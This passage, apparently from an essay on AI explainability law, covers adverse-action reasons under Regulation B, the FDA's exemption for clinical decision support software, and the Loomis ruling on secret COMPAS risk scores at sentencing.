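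Its requirements for understandability are weaker. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short. A list of features from feature gating might meet that standard if the selector hadn't hidden the real reasons, although the applicant still wouldn't know what to change. The rule about reasons also doesn't specify how accurate the model must be.

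Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device, but only if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended that developers describe in plain language the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify.

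If software fails this condition, the developer can still apply to sell it as a medical device. The FDA then assesses whether it is safe and effective for its intended use, which is close to the argument for treating a network like a drug. The exemption encourages developers to make software understandable, but an opaque model can still reach patients if the FDA finds it safe and effective. Neither route guarantees faithful explanations, although misleading ones could count against a device if they made it unsafe to use.

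US criminal courts have allowed even less explanation. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, although its developer kept the method secret. The court ruled that a score must not determine the sentence and that judges must receive written warnings, including that the method is secret and that no study has validated the scores for Wisconsin's population. The defendant could check his questionnaire answers, but not how COMPAS turned them into a score.
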